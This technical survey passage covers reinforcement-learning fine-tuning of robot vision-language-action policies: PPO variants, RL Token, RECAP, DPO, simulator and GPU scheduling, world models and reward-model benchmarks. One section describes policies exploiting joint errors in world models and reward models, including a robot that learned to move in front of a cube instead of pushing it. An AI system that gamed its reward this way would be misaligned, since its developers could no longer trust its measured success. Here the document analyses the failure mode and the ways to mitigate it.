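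Suppose that at one step the flow would have moved one number to 2.0, but noise with σ = 0.5 takes it to 2.5. If the resulting movement works well, training might shift the flow's own value to 2.2. Ignoring a constant, the log-density of 2.5 then rises from −0.5 to −0.18, so the ratio of the new density to the old is exp(0.32), or about 1.38. PPO's objective would stop increasing once that ratio reached 1.2.

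Several paths can end in the same movement, so the density of one path differs from the density of the movement. Zhang and colleagues proved that training on paths still changes the policy in the right direction on average. In their tests, the average increase was 135% in reward for simulated walking robots and 40% in success at manipulation tasks, with as few as one denoising step.

*πRL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to large VLAs in two versions. Flow-Noise follows ReinFlow. Flow-SDE adds noise of a fixed size and corrects the velocity so that, in theory, the extra noise doesn't change the overall distribution of movements. A variant of Flow-SDE adds noise at a single randomly chosen denoising step per chunk, so PPO needs the density of only that step. This made training about twice as fast as adding noise at every step.

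The vision-language model stayed frozen while PPO trained the 300-million-parameter action expert and a value function. The rewards came from simulators, which mostly checked whether the policy had completed the task. In one benchmark, the policy also earned 0.1 for gripping the object, to discourage it from throwing things.

| Model and training | LIBERO | ManiSkill | MetaWorld | CALVIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
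| π0, imitation only | 57.6% | 38.4% | 50.8% | 57.5% |
| π0, Flow-SDE | 96.1% | 78.8% | 78.1% | 61.7% |
| π0, Flow-Noise | 97.6% | 77.8% | 85.8% | 59.9% |
| π0.5, imitation only | 77.1% | 40.1% | 43.8% | 61.3% |
| π0.5, Flow-SDE | 97.9% | 90.9% | 70.7% | 87.0% |
| π0.5, Flow-Noise | 98.3% | 89.7% | 66.1% | 84.5% |

The CALVIN column gives the share of attempts in which the robot completed five tasks in a row. On LIBERO, π0.5 started from only 40 demonstrations and ended with a higher score than the 96.9% reached by a version that had imitated the full dataset.

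These results are strong evidence that PPO can train a flow-matching VLA in simulation. PPO also outperformed GRPO with π0.5 on LIBERO, reaching 97.9% against 91.5%. The gap was wider on LIBERO's long tasks, at 93.0% against 77.6%. Training the value function takes extra work, but it seems worthwhile when an episode contains many decisions.

The improvement carried over to unfamiliar scenes better than to unfamiliar tasks. When Chen and colleagues changed the textures, objects and starting positions in ManiSkill, training still raised π0.5's success rate from 26.4% to 49.3%. On five MetaWorld tasks left out of training, success fluctuated without clear improvement.

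The noise has a cost during training, because it makes the policy worse at the task until the policy has adapted. Chen and colleagues measured this on one LIBERO task set, with the noise switched on:

| Noise level | Success before reinforcement learning | Success after 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 62.3% | 59.5% |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 93.5% |
| 0.8 | 46.6% | 95.3% |

The lowest noise level reduced the initial success rate the least, but training was unstable and the policy improved much less. In tests without noise, its success rate rose from 65.2% to 73.1%, while the policy trained at the highest noise level reached 98.1%. The extra failures at higher noise levels only use computing time in a simulator, but on a real robot they would break objects and possibly injure people.

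πRL also needs a lot of attempts. On LIBERO, each round of training used 64 simulators eight times over, and the full schedule had 500 rounds. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out training on real robots for now. They did build a photorealistic simulation of a real arm's workspace, train a policy in it and run that policy on the arm. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at a pick-and-place task that the imitation-trained policy couldn't do at all.

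πRL's published success rates come from policies running without the added noise. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) leaves the noise on during tests, because its policy is meant to keep learning and would never run without it. Anyone who plans to let a robot learn on the job should test it the same way, since people would be near the noisy version.

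Another method, flow policy optimisation (FPO), builds its ratio from the flow-matching loss, the error that imitation training minimises, instead of calculating a density. If an update lowers the loss on a past action, FPO treats that action as having become more likely. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Policies for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) used a version of FPO to improve π0 on LIBERO and on a simulated two-armed robot.

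### Choosing the starting noise

In an ordinary flow-matching policy, the starting noise determines the whole movement. DSRL, a method from 2025, therefore leaves the VLA unchanged and trains a small policy to choose the noise. Its critic, a kind of value function that also takes the choice as input, estimates

Q(situation, noise) = expected total reward if the VLA starts from this noise

and the small policy learns to choose noise with a high Q. The frozen VLA then turns the noise into a movement, so nobody has to calculate how likely that movement was.

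With DSRL, the robot can make only movements that the VLA could already produce. This restriction keeps training stable and rules out many strange movements, but it also limits how much the robot can improve. It doesn't rule out dangerous movements that the VLA could already produce.

Liang and colleagues used this approach to train π0 on a real arm with rewards from Robometer. Their experiment comes close to full RLHF on a flow-matching robot policy, except that software rather than people generated the comparisons used to train the reward model.

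### A small network beside a frozen VLA

In *RL Token* (2026), Xu, Springenberg and colleagues at Physical Intelligence kept the VLA, π0.6, frozen and trained a small network, the actor, to edit the VLA's proposed actions. This let the robot make movements that the VLA would not produce on its own.

The actor needs to know what the cameras show, but the VLA's internal representation of a scene is too large for a small network to learn from quickly. Xu and colleagues trained an extra module to compress it into a single vector, the "RL token", from which a decoder could reconstruct the original. The actor receives this vector, the robot's own position and the VLA's proposed chunk. It outputs ten actions, or a fifth of a second of movement, and trains to minimise

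−Q(situation, chunk) + β × (distance between the chunk and the VLA's proposal)²

The first term pushes the actor towards chunks that the critic rates highly, and the second keeps those chunks close to the VLA's. Apart from a constant factor, the squared distance is the Gaussian KL divergence from the earlier example, so a large change is penalized far more than a small one. The actor might simply copy the proposal it receives, so the software blanks out the proposal in half of the training examples.

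The critic can learn from any recorded chunk, whether it came from the VLA, the actor or a person who took control. PPO has to discard its data after a few updates, but this method can reuse old attempts, which matters when each one takes time on a real robot.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on four tasks that need great precision: driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie, plugging in an Ethernet cable, and plugging in a charger. A person pressed a button to mark success, took over when necessary, and decided when to switch from the VLA to the actor. Training took 400 to 1,000 attempts per task (15 minutes to five hours of robot data). In the hardest part of the screw task, the success rate rose from 20% to 65%. In the hardest parts of the Ethernet and charger tasks, the robot became about three times as fast.

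On the Ethernet task, DSRL and imitation of people's corrections reached success rates similar to the method's but remained slower. The other two methods in the comparison, which choose one action at a time, failed to learn the task. Removing the penalty for distance from the VLA's proposal reduced performance more than removing any other part of the method, which suggests that a robot policy needs such a penalty even when its reward comes directly from a person.

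When the plug didn't go in at first, the trained robot also kept pressing and wiggled it, a technique that none of the demonstrations contained. The reward depended only on success, so it set no limit on how hard the robot could press. A person might prefer a slower attempt that is less likely to damage the socket, and a preference label could record that.

Xu and colleagues suggest that reward models could take over some of the human work. RLinf, an open-source training framework, has an implementation for π0.5 and a peg-insertion task. According to RLinf's *RL Token* guide, the operator presses the "b" key to hand control to the actor.

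### Training on pairs without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy on preference labels. It relies on a known result about the text RLHF objective, reward minus a KL penalty. The best policy for that objective gives each output a probability proportional to

π_ref(output) × exp(reward / β)

where π_ref is the reference policy. Rearranging this gives the reward in terms of the policy:

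reward = β × log(π(output) / π_ref(output)) + constant

If two outputs answer the same prompt, the constant is the same for both and cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. The predicted probability that a person prefers A to B is then

1 / (1 + exp(−β × (m_A − m_B)))

where m is the log-ratio for each output. Training adjusts the policy until these predictions fit the labels.

GRAPE applies DPO to pairs of robot episodes that the VLA produced. An episode's probability depends on the policy's actions and on how the environment responded to them. The environment's response to a given action doesn't depend on which policy chose it, so that part cancels out of the DPO loss, and computing the loss requires only the action probabilities.

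For example, a preferred episode might last 30 seconds and contain 1,050 action tokens. If training makes each of those tokens 1% more likely and leaves the other episode's probability unchanged, m_A is about 10.4. With β at 0.1, the predicted preference for the first episode rises from 50% to 74%. Training reinforces every token equally, including those from before the robot did anything the annotator liked.

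The derivation also assumes that the policy determines the whole episode, but outcomes depend partly on luck. If two policies act identically and one drops the cup because its handle was wet, training on the label still makes the other episode's actions more likely. The two episodes should start from the same scene, or the constants won't cancel.

In Lu and colleagues' LIBERO comparison, GRAPE did better than imitation learning but slightly worse than VLA-RL. DPO is simpler to run than PPO because it needs no reward model and no new episodes during training. A flow-matching policy would still need a substitute for the missing action probabilities.

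### RECAP turns reinforcement learning into imitation

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Physical Intelligence, trains an entire flow-matching VLA on real-world attempts. With its method, RECAP, the policy imitates all its past attempts, good and bad, with a text label that marks which actions were better than usual. When the robot is running, the software always gives the policy the label for better-than-usual actions.

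A person first marks each episode as a success or a failure. The software then assigns a reward of −1 for every step, 0 at the end of a success and a large penalty at the end of a failure. In a successful episode, the total reward still to come is therefore minus the number of steps left.

A value function learns to predict this total from the camera images and the instruction. It is a vision-language model with a 670-million-parameter backbone, smaller than the policy's. The software rescales totals to between −1 and 0, using the longest episode for that task, and divides the range into 201 bins. For each moment in a recorded episode, the model learns to predict which bin the actual total fell into. Its estimate is the average of the bins' values, weighted by the probability it gives each bin. If the bins are evenly spaced and the longest episode lasts ten minutes, each bin covers about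 three seconds.

The advantage of an action compares two of these estimates:

advantage = reward over the next N steps + value after them − value now

Suppose the value function predicts that finishing a shirt will take another 6,000 steps. After 50 good steps, it predicts 5,900 more. The advantage is −50 − 5,900 + 6,000 = +50, because 50 steps reduced the estimate by 100. If the arm instead spends those 50 steps swinging up and crumpling the shirt, the estimate might rise to 6,500, and the advantage would be −550.

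If the advantage is above a threshold for the task, the policy's input includes the words "Advantage: positive". Otherwise, it includes "Advantage: negative". During training, the software sometimes leaves the label out. When a person takes over to correct the robot, their actions always get the positive label, though Amin and colleagues acknowledge that these corrections aren't always the best possible actions.

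A small example shows why this improves the policy. Suppose past attempts picked up a shirt by the collar 40% of the time and by the sleeve 60% of the time. Three-quarters of the collar grips got a positive label, but only a quarter of the sleeve grips did. Collar grips therefore make up 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.15), or 67%, of the positive examples. A policy that imitates the data accurately will grip the collar 67% of the time when given the positive label, up from 40% in the past attempts.

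This training needs no probability ratio. The policy learns continuous actions with the usual flow-matching loss. Because the likelihood has no closed form, an earlier version of the paper *π∗0.6* (2025) relates this loss to the likelihood.

Amin and colleagues first trained the value function and the policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then fine-tuned the policy on demonstrations of each target task. They then repeated a cycle of collecting attempts, retraining the value function and retraining the policy. They restarted each round of training from the pretrained networks, rather than the previous round's, to stop errors from building up. A round took about 200 GPU-hours on average.

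The RECAP experiments used a two-armed robot that receives 50 commands a second. The table compares the final policy with one that had RECAP's pretraining and fine-tuning on demonstrations but hadn't learned from its own attempts. Throughput is the number of successful attempts per hour.

| Task | Result of learning from attempts |
|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | Success was already near its maximum. T-shirt throughput rose 50% over two rounds |
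| Varied laundry | Throughput more than doubled and failures fell by about half, but success stayed below 90% |
| Assembling boxes | About 90% success at folding and labelling a box within ten minutes. Throughput doubled in the second round |
| Making espresso | Throughput more than doubled, failures fell by about half and success passed 90% |

The T-shirt policy improved using 300 attempts per round and no corrections. For the boxes, each round used 600 attempts without help and 360 in which a person could step in. The espresso robot ran for 13 hours, and another robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. In a separate test, Amin and colleagues laid out T-shirts in a way that often led the earlier policy to fold them wrongly, with the collar off-centre or face down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot folded 97% correctly.

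Two other methods used the same T-shirt and shorts data as RECAP. One was a version of PPO that used a substitute for the missing likelihoods. The other, advantage-weighted regression, imitates actions with higher advantages more strongly. Both had much lower throughput than RECAP and struggled to improve on the starting policy. PPO was stable only with ε at 0.01, which allows only very small changes to the policy.

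This is good evidence that RECAP makes better use of a fixed set of recordings. It is weaker evidence about PPO in general, because PPO is designed to learn from fresh attempts by the current policy, and most of these recordings came from older policies or from people. PPO did very well in πRL, where a simulator supplied fresh attempts.

RECAP is related to preference-based RLHF, but its human feedback consists mostly of success labels and corrections, with no comparisons between episodes. The success labels reflect some judgement of quality, because annotators checked how neatly the robot had folded the laundry and whether it had damaged a box, but each episode got only a pass or a fail. The engineers decided in advance that faster is better. A robot that slows down because somebody is standing nearby falls behind schedule, so its careful actions may get the negative label.

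The same design could also use preferences. Torne and colleagues' policy also receives its scores as text, and those scores come from a reward model trained on comparisons. Such a model could supply RECAP's rewards, or a builder could add a second text label for harm, but Amin and colleagues did not test either idea.

### Credit across a chunk of actions

At 50 commands a second, the hardest part of one of Xu and colleagues' tasks lasts 250 to 1,000 steps, with a single reward at the end. The critic has to work out which steps earned it. Its training target for a chunk of C actions is

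target = discounted rewards during the chunk + γ^C × Q(next situation, next chunk)

Each update carries information about the reward back by one chunk. With one action per chunk, information about a success must pass through up to 1,000 estimates to reach the first action, and errors can build up. Using ten actions per chunk reduces this to at most 100 estimates. This probably explains why the two single-action methods failed on the Ethernet task, although one of them was also designed for a robot that takes only 10 commands a second, which may have contributed to its failure.

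But longer chunks make it harder to tell which action mattered. πRL adds up the rewards within a chunk and gives the whole chunk one advantage. Chen and colleagues tried three lengths on the same LIBERO tasks as in the noise test:

| Actions per chunk | Success before reinforcement learning | Success after 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56.0% | 93.5% |
| 10 | 60.7% | 93.3% |
| 20 | 70.3% | 87.5% |

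Policies with the longest action chunks performed best at the start of training but worst at the end. Chen and colleagues also found that the value function predicted rewards less accurately with longer chunks. They settled on chunks of ten actions for long tasks and five for the rest.

RL Token recovers some detail in two ways. It stores a chunk starting at every second step, so the chunks overlap and each second of data yields 25 examples instead of five. A jolt at step 12 then appears in five chunks, each with different neighbouring actions, which helps the critic separate the jolt from those actions. The critic also takes all 140 numbers in a chunk as input, so training can calculate how changing any one of them would affect the predicted reward. These calculations are only as accurate as the critic, which learns from a few hours of data and one reward per attempt.

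Neither method lets the policy react to changes within a chunk. At 50 commands a second, a policy that responded to every new image would have 20 milliseconds to compute each action, but π∗0.6 takes 100 to 150 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU. Robots running π0.6 typically carry out about 20 actions, lasting 0.4 seconds, before the model receives a new image. A hand moving at 1 m/s travels 40 cm in that time. Better rewards can teach the policy to keep its distance beforehand, but not to respond to something it hasn't yet observed.

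Reward models have a similar limit. Wu and colleagues' progress model takes about 0.35 seconds per score, during which the robot carries out 17 actions. A preference label is coarser still because it covers a whole episode. RECAP's value function can divide a success label among chunks because mistakes usually delay the task. But if the arm brushes somebody's face on the way to the laundry basket without delaying the folding, the estimated time remaining doesn't change, and the movement can get a positive label. Catching the contact would take a second value function that predicts harm and is trained on labels marking when each contact happened, and neither RECAP nor RL Token has one.

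## Generating practice attempts in simulators and on real robots

Reinforcement learning needs a steady supply of new attempts, and robots produce them slowly. Suppose a text framework updates a language model on 4,096 samples at a time. If each sample were a robot attempt lasting 90 seconds, including the time to put the objects back, one update would take 102 hours of robot time. Ten robots would need about 10 hours per update, and 500 updates would take them seven months running continuously.

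A simulator can run thousands of attempts at once. In *D-VLA*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on 16 GPUs and took eight minutes to finish a round, including both the training and about 164,000 simulated actions. At 80 actions per attempt, that is about 2,000 attempts, which would take the ten robots five hours.

### Dividing the GPUs

In simulated practice, physics code calculates how the objects move, a renderer draws what the cameras would show, and the policy turns those images into actions. A reward model scores the result, and a trainer updates the policy. Some simulators run the physics on CPUs, while others run it on the same GPUs that the policy runs on.

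These jobs depend on each other's output, so hardware often sits idle. *RL-VLA³* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) timed the π0.5 policy in the ManiSkill simulator. The policy took 9 seconds to produce 640 actions, and the simulator took 22 seconds to compute the results. If the two take turns on separate GPUs, the policy's GPUs are idle 71% of the time.

Most of these systems don't run a reward model, because the simulator can check for success. For example, RLinf's guide *RL on Lingbot-VLA Models* uses the simulator's own reward. RLHF would add the time needed to run a reward model. With Wu and colleagues' progress model, scoring every tenth action of the 640 would take about 22 seconds, as long as the simulation, if the queries run one at a time. Running them in batches or on more GPUs would shorten this.

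Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *RLinf-VLA*, built a framework with three ways to assign GPUs:

| Arrangement | How it works | Where time is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Collocated | Every GPU runs the simulator, policy and trainer in turn | The simulator and policy wait for each other while both occupy memory |
| Disaggregated | Each job has its own GPUs | The trainer's GPUs are idle during rollouts |
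| Hybrid | The simulator and policy use separate GPUs, and the trainer then uses all of them | The simulator and policy still wait for each other, unless their work overlaps |

The hybrid arrangement splits the simulated scenes into two groups so that the policy and the simulator can run at the same time. The policy chooses actions for one group while the simulator carries out the other group's actions, and then they swap groups. With Sun and colleagues' timings, this would cut a cycle from 31 seconds to 22 at best, a speed-up of 1.4 times.

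For OpenVLA on ManiSkill, the overlapping version was 1.88 times as fast as the disaggregated one on 8 GPUs and at least 1.61 times as fast on larger clusters. Overlapping didn't help OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs a chunk of actions at once. The simulator runs about 15 steps for each policy query, so the policy takes little time relative to the simulator, and running them in parallel saves little. On LIBERO and RoboTwin, RLinf-VLA ran 1.34 to 2.27 times as fast as SimpleVLA-RL, partly because it ran the simulated scenes more efficiently and skipped a repeated probability calculation.

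The policies also improved a great deal:

| OpenVLA-OFT in simulation | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| 130 LIBERO tasks, one policy | 42.1% | 98.1% |
| 25 ManiSkill tasks, one policy | 28.1% | 97.7% |
| ManiSkill, unfamiliar conditions | 18.3% | 77.1% |
| Six RoboTwin tasks, one policy each | 20.9% | 84.6% |

PPO learned faster when each scene started a new attempt as soon as the last one ended, instead of waiting for every scene to reach the time limit. There is much less evidence from real robots. In a drawer-closing test, OpenVLA succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts both before and after reinforcement learning, although it pushed the drawer more directly after the training.

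### Collecting attempts while the policy trains

RLinf-VLA pauses its rollouts while the trainer works. Sun and colleagues built RL-VLA³ on top of it to remove that pause. Each simulator sends its images to a queue as soon as they are ready. The policy processes the queued images once enough have arrived or the oldest has waited too long. Finished episodes go straight to the trainer, which doesn't wait for the rest.

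On Meta-World, running the simulators and policy independently raised throughput by 23%. Running the trainer at the same time brought the total gain to 81%. The largest gain on any benchmark was 85%. The policies learned about as much per simulated step as before.

On ManiSkill, RL-VLA³ was 79% faster than the ordinary method with the same GPU arrangement. The ordinary method ran faster when all the jobs shared every GPU, and RL-VLA³ was only 33% faster than that version. With shared GPUs, running the rollouts asynchronously made them slower because the GPUs had to switch between jobs more often.

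Guo and colleagues compared both frameworks with their own on 16 GPUs. The table gives seconds per round of training. Rollouts and training can overlap, so the total can be less than the sum of their times.

| Policy and framework | Total | Rollouts | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, RLinf-VLA (collocated) | 706 | 504 | 201 |
| π0.5, RL-VLA³ | 670 | 526 | 383 |
| π0.5, D-VLA | 488 | 461 | 452 |
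| OpenVLA-OFT, RLinf-VLA (collocated) | 1,877 | 259 | 1,608 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, RL-VLA³ | 961 | 354 | 814 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, D-VLA | 653 | 508 | 568 |

In RLinf-VLA, rollouts took most of the time for π0.5, but training took most of it for OpenVLA-OFT. A builder should therefore time the chosen policy before deciding how many GPUs to give the simulator.

### Stale attempts

When rollouts and training run at the same time, the trainer learns from attempts by older versions of the policy. Suppose version 100 starts an episode. The trainer has reached version 103 when the episode ends, and the episode waits in a queue until version 107. It is then seven versions out of date, three from the rollout and four from the queue. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates these two delays in language-model training and warns that higher throughput doesn't necessarily make the policy improve faster.

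PPO copes badly with old data. If the current policy is already twice as likely as the old one to take a good action, the ratio is outside PPO's limit and the trainer learns nothing from that action. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AcceRL*, another asynchronous framework, reduce the weight of such examples gradually instead:

weight = exp(−½ × (ln(ratio) / σ)²)

With σ at 0.5, an action with a ratio of 1.2 keeps 94% of its weight, one with a ratio of 2 keeps 38%, and one with a ratio of 4 keeps 2%. The trainer also recalculates the value estimates with its current network. On four GPUs, AcceRL completed 2,000 training steps in about 6.5 hours, while RLinf took 15.8 hours.

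Human labels add another delay. If annotators take a day to score an attempt and the trainer updates the policy every hour, the policy that made the attempt is 24 versions old when the score arrives. PPO trains on attempts from a recent policy, so it needs a reward model even if people are willing to label every attempt. Retraining the reward model also makes its old scores out of date, so the software should keep the recordings and rescore them.

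### Practising in generated video

Developers have to build a simulator's objects and scenes. A world model, such as the video model in SafeDojo, replaces them with generated video. It learns from recordings, so a new scene may need only a photograph and an instruction.

*World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun et al., 2026) trained OpenVLA-OFT this way. The policy proposes actions from a starting image, the world model generates the next frames, and the policy responds to those. After up to 40 steps, GPT-4o judges from the video whether the robot completed the task. GRPO compares eight attempts from the same image and updates the policy. Training took one to two days on four GPUs.

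The researchers then tested the policy on real robots, with 50 attempts per task. For comparison, they trained the same starting policy in SIMPLER, a conventional simulator. They also trained a version to imitate successful attempts from the world model.

| Real task | Imitation of demonstrations | With imagined successes added | Reinforcement learning in SIMPLER | Reinforcement learning in the world model |
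|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 40% | 30% | 34% | 58% |
| Close drawer | 62% | 60% | 74% | 62% |
| Eggplant into sink | 4% | 10% | 32% | 72% |
| Eggplant into basket | 8% | 17% | 40% | 78% |
| Average | 29% | 29% | 45% | 68% |

This is good evidence that practice in generated video can help a real robot, but weaker evidence that world models are better than simulators, because the rewards also differed. The starting policy rarely finished most tasks in SIMPLER, so Sharma and colleagues rewarded partial progress there. However, the SIMPLER training included copies of the test scenes, while the world-model training didn't include the test tasks.

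AcceRL can also use a world model. A second network estimates the probability of success from each generated image, and the policy's reward is the change in that probability, much like the progress differences that Ng and colleagues analysed. On one set of LIBERO tasks, this reduced the number of steps in the original simulator by a factor of about 200. That figure excludes the recordings used to pretrain the world model, which the AcceRL paper gives as 1,000 episodes in one place and 2,000 in another. Lu, Wang and colleagues haven't yet tested it on physical robots.

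### When the world model and the reward model are both wrong

Errors in generated video build up because each new frame depends on earlier ones. If each chunk of actions has a 2% chance of introducing a serious error, the chance that an attempt contains at least one is 15% for 8 chunks and 77% for 72.

The reward model then scores the video without access to what would really have happened. In an example from *WoVR* (2026), the world model showed a successful grasp, but the real robot missed the object when it made the same movements. Even a perfectly accurate reward model would have rewarded the grasp shown in the video.

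Suppose 20 of 100 imagined attempts would succeed in reality. The world model wrongly shows success in 8 of the other 80, and the reward model wrongly accepts 4 of the remaining 72. If the reward model also accepts those 8 and all 20 real successes, 12 of the 32 rewarded attempts are failures. Training makes the movements in those 12 more common, so the policy gradually finds the situations in which the two models' errors make failures look like successes.

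This happened in *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), where a policy learned to move in front of a cube instead of pushing it properly, because the world model didn't reproduce positions accurately enough. The researchers retrained the world model on recordings of the policy's real attempts, and the policy trained in the new version was more precise. A fixed world model would keep having this problem. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), it fails most often in situations the policy reaches only after it has changed.

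Researchers have tried several other protections. AcceRL starts from real images and keeps its imagined attempts short. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) also proposes short attempts, and it keeps the policy close to its original behaviour, as a KL penalty does. *HaWMPO* (2026) adds a model that estimates how unrealistic each piece of video is and uses that estimate to adjust the reward.

*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) regenerates videos of successful attempts from different random noise and discards an attempt if the reward model judges the new video a failure. This catches errors that vary with the noise but misses those that occur every time. For example, a world model that has never learned that a full cup can spill will show a dry table in both videos.

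That weakness matters most for harmful outcomes, because ordinary robot recordings contain few accidents for a world model to learn from. The model's output is also video, which doesn't include contact forces.

### Resets, wear and operators

Practice on real robots avoids simulation errors, but it needs people and equipment. If resetting the scene takes 30 of the 90 seconds in the opening example, each update requires 34 hours of resetting. AIhub notes that earlier experiments used equipment installed around the robot to reset the scene and measure the reward. An ordinary kitchen doesn't have this equipment. A robot could learn to put the objects back itself, but then the builder would need a reward for that task too.

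Sharma and colleagues list operator time, wear and safety as the main concerns with practice on real robots, and failures are frequent early in training. If one operator can supervise two robots, ten robots need five operators, who would spend about 51 hours on each update.

*Robots Must Be Ephemeralized* (2021) also describes the difficulty of maintaining thousands of robots that wear down at different rates. Wear can distort the rewards too. If the rubber on one robot's gripper has worn smooth, the robot may choose a good action but still drop the cup and get a low score. Recording which robot made each attempt lets the builder check for this.

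### Rewards can arrive late, but stops can't

An eight-billion-parameter reward model stored at two bytes per parameter needs 16 GB of memory for its weights alone. A mobile robot that already carries a large policy may not have the memory or battery power to run it. The reward model can instead run on a nearby workstation or in a data centre, as long as its score arrives in time to be useful.

| Signal | When the robot or trainer needs it | Where the software can run |
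|---|---|---|
| Score for a finished attempt | Before the next update, which may be hours later | Data centre |
| Decision that an attempt is over | Within about a second | Nearby workstation, or a data centre with a good connection |
| Choice between proposed actions | Before the robot moves | On the robot or a nearby workstation |
| Signal to stop a dangerous movement | Within milliseconds | On the robot |

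Methods such as RECAP collect hundreds of attempts before each round of training, so they don't need scores immediately. Liang and colleagues' real-robot experiment needed scores sooner, because Robometer's output also determined when each attempt ended.

An emergency stop can't depend on a large remote model. On top of the model's own delay, a network delay of 50 milliseconds lets an arm moving at 1 m/s travel another 5 cm. A controller on the robot that checks a force sensor 1,000 times a second can start braking within about a millimetre of movement. It also keeps working if the network fails.

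A system therefore needs two separate harm signals. One comes from the certified limits below the policy, which stop the movement immediately. The other is the harm cost used for training, which can arrive hours later, after an annotator or a large model has examined the recording. Recording should continue after a stop so that the annotator can judge whether the stop came in time.

### Will simulators or deployed robots provide the practice?

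Vedder, in his 2026 essay *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robot policies to practice mainly in simulators. He has "a high degree of confidence" in recreating real situations in a traditional simulator, training the policy there and then running it on a real robot. He argues mainly from the history of language models, which first imitated huge amounts of text and then became more reliable through reinforcement learning. He thinks robot models are still at the imitation stage and that people can't keep correcting them by hand for every new task.

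World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) supports the same approach, although the company has a commercial interest in it. In July 2026, World Labs announced that SceniX, which turns real scenes into simulations for robot training, had joined the company.

Real robots provide some evidence for this view. The robotics company Figure used simulation to train a humanoid to walk, and the physical robot then walked without further adjustment. The Decoder's *Ai2 releases new robotics models trained entirely in simulation* reports that MolmoBot, from the research institute Ai2, can pick up objects and open drawers and doors after training only on simulated data. Ai2 built more than 230,000 indoor scenes, and one of its researchers says greater variety narrows the gap between simulation and reality.

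The main objection to simulated practice is that simulators often get contact wrong. Understanding AI's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* contrasts walking with hammering a nail. A floor barely changes when a robot steps on it, but a hammer shifts in the robot's grip. If the simulated friction is slightly wrong, the robot can learn a technique that fails in reality. Ropes and half-full glasses of wine are also hard to simulate.

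A gripper holding a cup shows how this happens. To hold a cup of weight W between two fingers, each finger has to press with a force of at least

F = W / (2 × friction coefficient)

A 300-gram cup weighs about 2.9 newtons. If the simulator sets the friction coefficient to 0.6, two fingers can hold the cup by pressing with 2.5 newtons each, so a policy that presses with 3 newtons never drops it in simulation. If the real coefficient is 0.4, each finger needs 3.7 newtons, and the same policy lets the cup slip every time. If training varied the coefficient down to 0.3, the policy would learn to press with at least 4.9 newtons, which would hold the cup but might crush something softer.

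More realistic physics doesn't always improve results. *Reticulating Splines*, a blog post on simulation and control, describes driving research in which a simple, inaccurate model worked as well as a more accurate one, and argues that nobody knows in advance how accurate a simulator needs to be.

Other researchers train on real robots, which avoids errors in simulated physics. In *From Generalists to Specialists*, Zhang and Anwar argue for using this training to turn general policies into specialists. The strongest evidence comes from Physical Intelligence, whose RECAP method improved laundry folding and espresso making. Its RL Token made robots better at inserting cables and screws, where contact matters most. In *KinetIQ Ascend*, Humanoid describes reinforcement learning on its production robots and claims that performance improves predictably with more robot time.

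These methods use far fewer attempts than in the opening calculation because they reuse old data and start from a policy that already works fairly well. RECAP used 600 attempts per round in one test, which would take ten robots an hour and a half at 90 seconds per attempt. So far, these methods have improved policies on a small number of tasks.

Collecting practice data from paying customers is harder because robots have to be useful before anyone will deploy them, but they may need data from deployment to become useful. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, calls this a "chicken-and-egg problem" in Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*.

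The evidence so far favours simulators for walking and simple handling of rigid objects, and real practice for tasks that depend on precise contact. Vedder's comparison with language models is weakest on those contact tasks, because a program can check a maths answer exactly but a simulator only approximates friction. Teaching a robot to avoid physical harm is difficult with both approaches. Understanding AI notes that nobody can yet simulate the behaviour of people and animals well, and a real robot shouldn't practise around them until its policy is fairly safe.

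## Testing the reward model before and during training

A policy can train against a reward model for days, and it learns from wrong scores as readily as from right ones. To find these errors, developers can measure the reward model's accuracy on unfamiliar episodes, change the instruction and check that the score changes with it, score failed attempts by the policy they are about to train, and finally train the policy and count its successes on a robot. Harm is so rare that it needs separate tests.

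### Accuracy on unfamiliar episodes

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) introduced RoboRewardBench, a widely used public test of reward models. The model receives a video and an instruction and scores the final state from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). Most of the recordings come from Open X-Embodiment, where nearly every episode is a successful demonstration, so the researchers had to create failure examples from successful ones.

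Relabelling and clipping both turn existing robot videos into examples with lower scores. Relabelling keeps the video and changes the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove earns partial credit if the new instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, because the robot moved the pepper. It earns none if the new instruction is to clean the pot. GPT-5 mini described each video and planned an instruction for each score from 1 to 4, a smaller language model wrote the instructions, and GPT-5 mini checked them. Clipping ends the video early, such as while the pepper is still in the air, and leaves the instruction unchanged.

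Lee and colleagues also added RoboArena's human-scored tests of real policies. The resulting dataset had 45,072 examples for training, 6,232 for validation and 2,831 for testing. No original task description appeared in more than one of the three sets. One person reviewed each test example, and the researchers discarded any whose label the reviewer rejected.

RoboReward trains two models, RoboReward 4B and 8B, and compares them with 20 others. It measures mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted score and the correct one. If the scores from 1 to 5 were equally common, a model that always predicted 3 would have an error of 1.2.

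| Model | Overall error | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B (1st of 22) | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, from which RoboReward 8B started | 0.892 | 0.847 |
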